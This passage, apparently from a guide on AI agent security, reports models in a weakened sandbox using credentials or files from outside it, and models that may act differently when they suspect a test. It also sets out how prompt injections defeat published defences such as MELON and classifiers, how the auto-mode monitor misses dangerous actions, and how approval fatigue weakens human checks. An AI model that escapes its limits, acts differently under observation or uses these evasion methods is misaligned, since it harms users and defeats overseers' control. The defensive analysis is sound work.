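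The developer can keep some of this information by storing it in fixed fields. If a supplier proposes a visit on Thursday at two, ordinary software can check that the date and time are valid and save them. The supplier may have lied about the time, but the fields can't hold an instruction. A note about what the supplier wants to discuss is harder to make safe. jFriedensreich knew of no better method than having a model shorten such text and a person check it, and conceded that the person would miss anything an attacker had encoded to be invisible to people.

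## Approving actions when an agent needs all three capabilities

Dividing an agent's work between contexts makes the agent harder to build and usually limits what it can do, so many developers want all three capabilities in one session. Meta's rule allows this if the agent works under supervision. One objection is that if most useful agents need all three, most will rely on this exception, and the rule will protect people only as well as the supervision does.

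### How many agents have all three

Willison's remarks partly support the objection. When he named the lethal trifecta, he called access to private data "one of the most common purposes of tools in the first place". In *Living dangerously with Claude*, he also describes getting "enormous value" from coding agents that he runs with as few restrictions as possible, although the risks worry him deeply.

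*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), from the security company Adversa AI, assessed 100 agent products and found the trifecta in 98% of them. In eight of the ten product classes, including coding, browser and office agents, every product had it.

The figure is a share of well-known products, not of agents in use. The team picked products for their importance in the market, and Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* says the scores describe each product's documented default settings, which a customer may have changed. The report and the scoring rules also define the third condition differently. In the report it is the ability to execute tools, while in the scoring rules it is a default channel for sending data outside. An agent whose only tool reads files would meet the first definition but not the second. The result is still good evidence that general-purpose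 products usually come with all three capabilities turned on.

A product can have all three capabilities without needing them for every task. The mail assistant needs only A and B to summarise the office worker's mail, and only A and C to compare packaging suppliers on the open web. It needs all three to send Bob the file he asked for. If the developer withholds C until a task requires an outward action, nearly every product can use the exception and still need it for only a few actions a day.

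### What the exception requires

The exception in *Agents Rule of Two* requires a person's approval or another reliable check, but Meta doesn't list the actions that need it. Its travel assistant asks the user to confirm every reservation and deposit. For an agent that could leak data, the check has to come before the data leaves.

Meta concedes that asking a person to approve actions is disruptive or ineffective when an agent runs in the background. It hopes "oversight agents", models that check other models, will eventually take over these approvals. For now, it prefers ordinary software limits and human approval.

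### What a request has to show

Suppose the office worker asks for a summary of her unread mail, and the hidden paragraph in the delivery enquiry leads the assistant to call the send-mail tool. The program around the model stops the call and asks her to approve it. She could see either of these requests.

| | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Use send_mail?" | "Send a new email from your account" |
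| Recipient | not shown | the full address, and "You have never written to this address" |
| Content | "Follow-up to the delivery enquiry" | the whole message, with the password-reset link highlighted |
| Source of the address | not shown | "This address appears in an unread message from a stranger" |
| Her own request | not shown | "You asked for a summary of your unread mail" |
| Can she undo it? | not shown | "No" |
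| Choices | allow, always allow | send once, refuse, open the stranger's message |

The poor request describes the tool accurately but doesn't give the user enough information to decide. Its description of the content also comes from the model, which by this point is following the attacker's instructions. The agent that asks for approval therefore also chooses the evidence, which Neelou and colleagues call the most consequential gap in the defences of agents that run business processes. To avoid this, the surrounding program should fill in the good request from the call itself. It can find the source of the address by searching the context for it, or more reliably by tracking labels as CaMeL does. It should also show the whole message without scrolling, since the WhatsApp attack on Cursor hid stolen chats beyond the edge of the confirmation window.

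A good approval request is harder to write for a coding agent, because a command may not reveal its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval request was part of the cause. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and even a careful programmer can't judge that code from the command alone.

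People may not pay attention to an approval request even when it is clearly worded. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research on permission prompts, in which people did not always understand the requests and paid less attention to repeated warnings.

### How people respond to many requests

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. Some faced hundreds of requests in a session.

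According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. But by June 2026, 62% of users had also reduced the number of requests they see, by switching off the checks at some point or telling the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust.

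Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since a user may reject a plan because she wants a different approach.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how often people catch a dangerous request. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

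The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared this with *auto mode*, a setting in which a second model checks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
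|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the person and auto mode, 943 would have been blocked, only six more than with auto mode alone. A tired person who checks everything after the software therefore adds almost no protection. The table also shows that 110 clearly dangerous commands, about one in ten, would have passed both checks.

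The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who clicked through requests fastest may also have been more likely to reach 50, which could account for some of the drop.

The study is strong evidence that asking people to approve a stream of routine requests is a poor safeguard, but 13.6% is not the rate for real users. The testers were not protecting their own files or their employer's systems. People with their own work at risk might read more carefully, though a deadline might make them less careful. The article also doesn't list the commands or report how many harmless ones auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The commands were clearly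 dangerous, so neither percentage applies to an injected request that resembles ordinary work, such as a request to email an unfamiliar address.

People did better in a smaller experiment that gave them fewer requests, written in plain language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Only 21% of them let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 35% let it read private messages and 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. The two studies don't measure the same thing, because here the assistant overstepped on its own rather than under attack, and many of the seven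 actions were mild.

Yan's results are also evidence against two attractive remedies. One group of participants saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven excesses, and blocked 53.9% of the seven. Removing harmless requests did not make people more careful, at least over such a short day. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excesses they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of the seven overall.

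### How auto mode works

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a middle path between asking about every file change and command, and never asking. Since August it has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks:

1. A *probe* scans what the agent's tools return. If a web page or file seems to contain an injection, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context.
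2. A *classifier*, which is itself a language model, examines an action before it runs. It skips actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project. It checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests, against more than twenty rules and against what the user has asked for.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. Injected text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent can't sway its decision by explaining a call. In the attack on the office worker, such a classifier would receive her request for a summary and a call that doesn't fit it, because the call sends a reset link to an outside address.

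If she asks the assistant to reply to the supplier, the same design prevents the classifier from checking whether the address in the call came from the supplier's message or the stranger's. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and accepts it in return for better resistance to injection.

The classifier works in two stages to save time. A quick filter first allows or blocks each action, erring towards blocking. The model then reasons at length only about the actions the filter blocked. Anthropic measured the errors after each stage.

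| Error | Test material | Quick filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous action allowed | 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft allowed | 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product tolerable to use, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) is not permission to overwrite the project's history. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases.

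*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, found a considerably higher miss rate on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. File edits that the classifier doesn't check were a large part of the reason. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so their rate would overstate misses in ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since its first release.

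When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. This works well when the agent has simply made a mistake, but it gives a hijacked agent several more attempts.

### A tired person or a fallible check

Anthropic's best argument for making auto mode the default is that few users were reviewing every action carefully. Many had already switched approval requests off, and for them any competent check is an improvement. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own settings, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.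 The injection test that Anthropic commissioned also supports its choice, since no attempt succeeded with auto mode on.

Willison was unconvinced when auto mode appeared, because a safeguard that relies on a model may treat similar cases differently. He wanted coding agents to run in a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections deterministically. He also noticed that the default rules let an agent install any package already on the project's list. That morning, attackers had compromised a widely used package called LiteLLM, and the rules would have let an agent install it in any project that listed it.

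The August figures changed Willison's view of human approval more than his view of auto mode. He now accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that it allowed. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Later that month, he reported an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that, by Rehberger's account, got past auto mode in most attempts.

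People and classifiers also fail differently. A person's attention varies with the hour and the length of the session, and an attacker can't easily predict it. A classifier doesn't tire, but every customer has the same one, so an attacker can buy the product, practise until an attack works, and then use it against many people. Auto mode is therefore better suited to catching an agent's own mistakes, which don't adapt, than to stopping a determined attacker.

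This makes it doubtful that auto mode alone is the "reliable means of validation" that Meta had in mind for an agent with all three capabilities. Anthropic itself says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A sandbox with a short list of permitted destinations limits the damage when the classifier is wrong, and the classifier can catch some misuse of what the sandbox permits.

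### Which actions should go to a person

Because people have limited attention, the developer should reserve approval requests for actions that could do serious harm and can't be reversed. A developer might divide the mail assistant's actions as follows.

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Small harm** | Act without asking: save a draft, file a newsletter | Use fixed limits and an automated check: confirm a meeting time with a known colleague |
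| **Large harm** | Act on a copy, then show all the changes at once: reorganise the whole inbox | Ask a person each time: send a private file outside the company, delete mail permanently, make a payment |

Ordinary software should sort the actions, using facts such as the recipient's domain, whether there is an attachment, or the amount of money. If the model sorted them, an injection could make it classify a payment as low-risk. The theft of the reset link would fall in the bottom right-hand cell, because the message contains private data and goes to a stranger.

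*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, divides actions in a similar way. Its agents read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but a person has to confirm each job the agents submit. The agents also have to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter their own permissions.

Developers can also move actions out of the right-hand column. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads sensitive files, such as those containing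 passwords, because reading can't be undone. A mail program could similarly hold outgoing messages for an hour so the office worker has time to cancel one.

For irreversible actions that involve money, identity or infrastructure, Neelou and colleagues recommend approval from two separate people. They also recommend that companies ban "always allow" buttons by policy, because users gradually weaken the safeguard by clicking them for convenience. The developer also needs to limit total payments. Otherwise an attacker who can't get a £5,000 payment past the office worker could have the assistant make a hundred payments of £50, each too small to need her approval.

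## Testing whether injected instructions still succeed

Approval requests and payment limits matter because an attacker can still fool the model. Meta offered its rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, but it did not say what success rate would count as reliable. A developer who wants to know whether a model is reliable enough can run two kinds of test. One measures how often an attacker can fool the model. The other assumes the attacker fully controls the model and checks what the rest of the system would let the attacker do.

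A success rate of 1% applies only to the model and attacks tested. It can change when the vendor updates the model or someone writes a better attack. The second kind of test gives a more lasting result, because a better-worded injection can't give an agent a tool it lacks.

### The mail assistant under an attacker's control

For the second test, the developer can type the tool calls herself, without a language model, and try to do as much harm as possible. Suppose she has removed the mail assistant's outward actions, so it can only search the inbox, read messages and the calendar, read stored copies of web pages, save drafts and answer the office worker. She puts an invented password-reset link in a test account and tries to get it out of the account.

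| What the developer tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Send the link to an outside address | Fails, because no tool sends mail |
| Open a web address that contains the link | Fails, unless the page reader contacts the live site when it has no stored copy |
| Save a draft to the attacker containing the link | The draft stays in the account unless the office worker sends it |
| Put the link in the address of an image, in a draft or an answer | Succeeds if the program that displays the text loads outside images |
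| Delete the reset message | Fails, because no tool deletes mail |
| Give the office worker false bank details for a supplier | Succeeds |

The developer can fix two of these problems by making the page reader return an error when it has no stored copy and blocking outside images wherever drafts and answers appear. The false bank details remain a problem because the assistant has to be able to answer its user. She should also log every outgoing request during the test, not just search the traffic for the link, because data can leak in pieces. Ayush Paul's website obtained a name through a series of requests, none of which contained the whole name.

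This test produces a list of only the possible harms the tester thinks of. Before the EchoLeak attack, a tester who didn't know that a Teams service would forward requests could have given Microsoft 365 Copilot a passing result.

Models can be good at finding such gaps even when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic tested its recent models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The newer models are also more capable, so the drop presumably comes from greater restraint. A developer running the second kind of test should not count on that restraint, because she is assuming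 the attacker controls the model.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

To measure how often injected instructions succeed, researchers commonly use a fixed set of attacks, such as those in AgentDojo. This takes little work and lets them compare results. But developers can prepare a defence for attacks they already know, while a real attacker can study the defence and adjust the attack to it. This is called an *adaptive* attack, and the attacker usually develops it by trying a version, looking at the result and improving it.

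One example in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice. The first run is normal, and in the second, MELON replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from injected text, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

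The researchers gave an automated attacker full knowledge of MELON's design. The attacker soon added a note to the injection telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instructions. The agent then made the malicious call in the first run but not in the second, so MELON found no match. This attack succeeded 95% of the time. The automated attacker had succeeded 76% of the time even without knowing about the defence.

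### Twelve defences from 2025

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in this way, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. For each defence, they chose the adaptive attack that seemed most likely to work. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers introducing the defences had reported success rates near zero. The table shows the results for the eight prompt injection defences they tested on AgentDojo.

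| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks off the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | use a separate classifier to look for injections | over 90% each |
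| PIGuard | uses a separate classifier to look for injections | 71% |
| MELON | compares two runs of the agent | 95% |

The first two defences had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. The classifiers failed partly because many of the successful injections looked harmless. One described deleting a file as company policy for logging a rescheduled meeting. A classifier strict enough to catch that message would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

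The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants' injections beat all 40 challenges, which covered some of the 12 defences. On a subset where the researchers could compare people with the automated search, people collectively succeeded in all the cases and the search in 69%.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing the mail assistant would lack. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the automated attacks on the classifiers received the classifiers' confidence scores. The researchers also placed no tight limit on computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could withstand a determined attacker, not measuring the resources an attack would need. They still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

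All 12 defences try either to keep the model from obeying the attacker or to detect that something is wrong, and none removes a tool from the agent. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on such defences alone, but it gives no reason to doubt limits that ordinary software enforces on what an agent can do.

### Newer models

Models have become more resistant to injection since these tests, even without an added defence. Hofer and colleagues tried automated attacks on undefended agents in 80 test cases from AgentDojo, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the most successful method, a language model writes an injection and revises it based on the agent's response. This worked in about 45% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but in 4.7% against GPT-5.

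Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, but at least one attack succeeded in 30% of the pairs. The researchers developed four injections and ran each six times, so each pair had 24 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 68% of the pairs would have had at least one success. The successes were instead concentrated in fewer pairs, where attacks worked roughly one time in six, so an attacker who finds such a task can succeed much more often than average.

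The success rate also depends on which model writes the injections. For injections designed to work across many tasks, it fell from 4.7% to 0.4% when GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5. A developer who tested only with GPT-5-mini would have underestimated GPT-5's success rate by a factor of more than ten.

GPT-5 mostly ignored injections that claimed special authority, such as a fake system override. It was more vulnerable to injections that looked like part of its task. One successful injection looked like ordinary payment instructions on a bill. Another claimed that the agent had to delete a file before it could create the calendar event the user wanted. GPT-5 often asked for more details before acting. This defeated many attacks but would help less in an agent that runs unattended.

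Companies publish some of their results in *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. But Anthropic also warns in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

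In a public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant and get it to reveal a secret. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt included instructions never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data out because of an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Commenting on the challenge, Willison (2026) took a short section on prompt injection in OpenAI's June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, together with his own experience, as a sign that training has made these attacks much harder.

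Willison still wouldn't use such an assistant where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed. Injections also continue to work on some widely used products. In July 2026 he described an attack by Håkon Måløy on Copilot in Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter the document a user was writing and copy the instructions into it, where they could affect the next one. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix, but by then it had not released one that covered the full class of attack.

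### The test with 720 attempts

The best result so far is for Claude Code in auto mode. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, tested it in July 2026 on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft, financial fraud or password theft. The company ran each scenario ten times, for a total of 720 attempts, and also tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

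| Agent and model | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with its latest models | permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

The two Codex rates correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts. The 0.09% for Claude Code fits two successes in 2,160 attempts, or 720 for each of three models. If so, the models resisted nearly every attack, leaving only about two for auto mode to stop. The test is therefore good evidence about the models but little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

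The attacks were not adaptive in Nasr and colleagues' sense. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the reported test. Hofer and colleagues found that injections can succeed much less often on a different model. Some injections optimised on Qwen3-4B worked in roughly 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks optimised against Opus 5 and auto mode might therefore succeed more often than Trajectory Labs' did.

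The comparison with OpenAI also needs some caution. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, which could change its score. Anthropic paid for the test and sells one of the two products.

A separate exercise was closer to the second kind of test, because it started with misbehaviour and measured whether auto mode caught it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had got past auto mode and held back others for a second round. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weak points, so 7%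 is not the miss rate in ordinary use, but it suggests that auto mode would miss some harmful actions if an attacker had already fooled the model.

### What no successes in 720 attempts can establish

A test without a single success does not prove that the success rate is zero. Suppose every attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with 720 failures at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

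$$(1-p)^{720} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/720} \approx 0.0042.$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.4%. It may be much lower, but the test can't establish that. At the upper limit, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once:

$$1 - (1-0.0042)^{1000} \approx 98\%.$$

This calculation treats the ten runs of each scenario as ten separate pieces of evidence. That is generous, because a model that refuses an injected instruction once will probably refuse the same instruction again. If all ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the real sample would be the 72 scenarios, and the limit would be

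$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/72} \approx 4\%.$$

In that case, up to about one in 25 scenarios of this kind could contain an attack that works. An attacker who found one could reuse it against other people who use the same agent. The right limit for the test is probably between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how much results vary between runs. Testing three models doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't add new scenarios.

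At a success rate of 1%, an attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The next table gives the same calculation for other rates, and shows how many independent attempts would all have to fail for a tester to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts | Failures needed to rule out a higher rate |
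|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.4% | 33% | 98% | about 750 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | about 30,000 |

The 6,000 failed emails to Irarrázaval's assistant would give a limit of about 0.05% on the same assumptions. But many people probably tried similar ideas, so the emails were not 6,000 independent tests.

These limits also assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but an adaptive attacker looks for exceptions. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96% when the attacks changed, and testing more of the old attacks would not have predicted that increase. Attackers also find new ways to deliver instructions. In August 2026 Willison described research in which injected instructions were much more likely to succeed when placed in a model's stored reasoning than when injected in ordinary ways.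 The researchers could no longer carry out the attack after telling the vendors about it, but a test designed before they discovered it would probably have missed it.

A model may also act differently when its input looks like a test. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, raised the possibility of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a prompt injection test, a model might refuse instructions in an obviously invented email but follow them in a convincing one.

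### The call for independent confirmation

Based on the 720 attempts, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote on Twitter that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code's users, but he wants more independent confirmation first. He had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026 and would like to be wrong.

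Willison (2026) argues that a low average attack success rate is not enough. In application security, he writes, "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He doubts auto mode could stop a malicious package, which might look routine and only include instructions to download some model files before running its tests. He also accepted a reader's objection that Johann Rehberger's later attack on auto mode was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from a website.

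Independent confirmation would need testers whom the vendor does not pay, and attacks adapted to both the current model and its safeguards. Nasr and colleagues recommend including human attackers and giving them the details of every defence. Testing many different scenarios would also be more informative than repeating a few many times. If repeated runs of a scenario mostly give the same result, 300 distinct scenarios without a successful attack would support a much lower upper limit on the attack success rate than 72 scenarios run ten times each. The testers should report results for each scenario, so that a developer can tell a small risk spread across all tasks from a serious weakness in one. They would also have to repeat the tests for new models. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but the published tests cover only Claude Code,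 with models that the company has since replaced.
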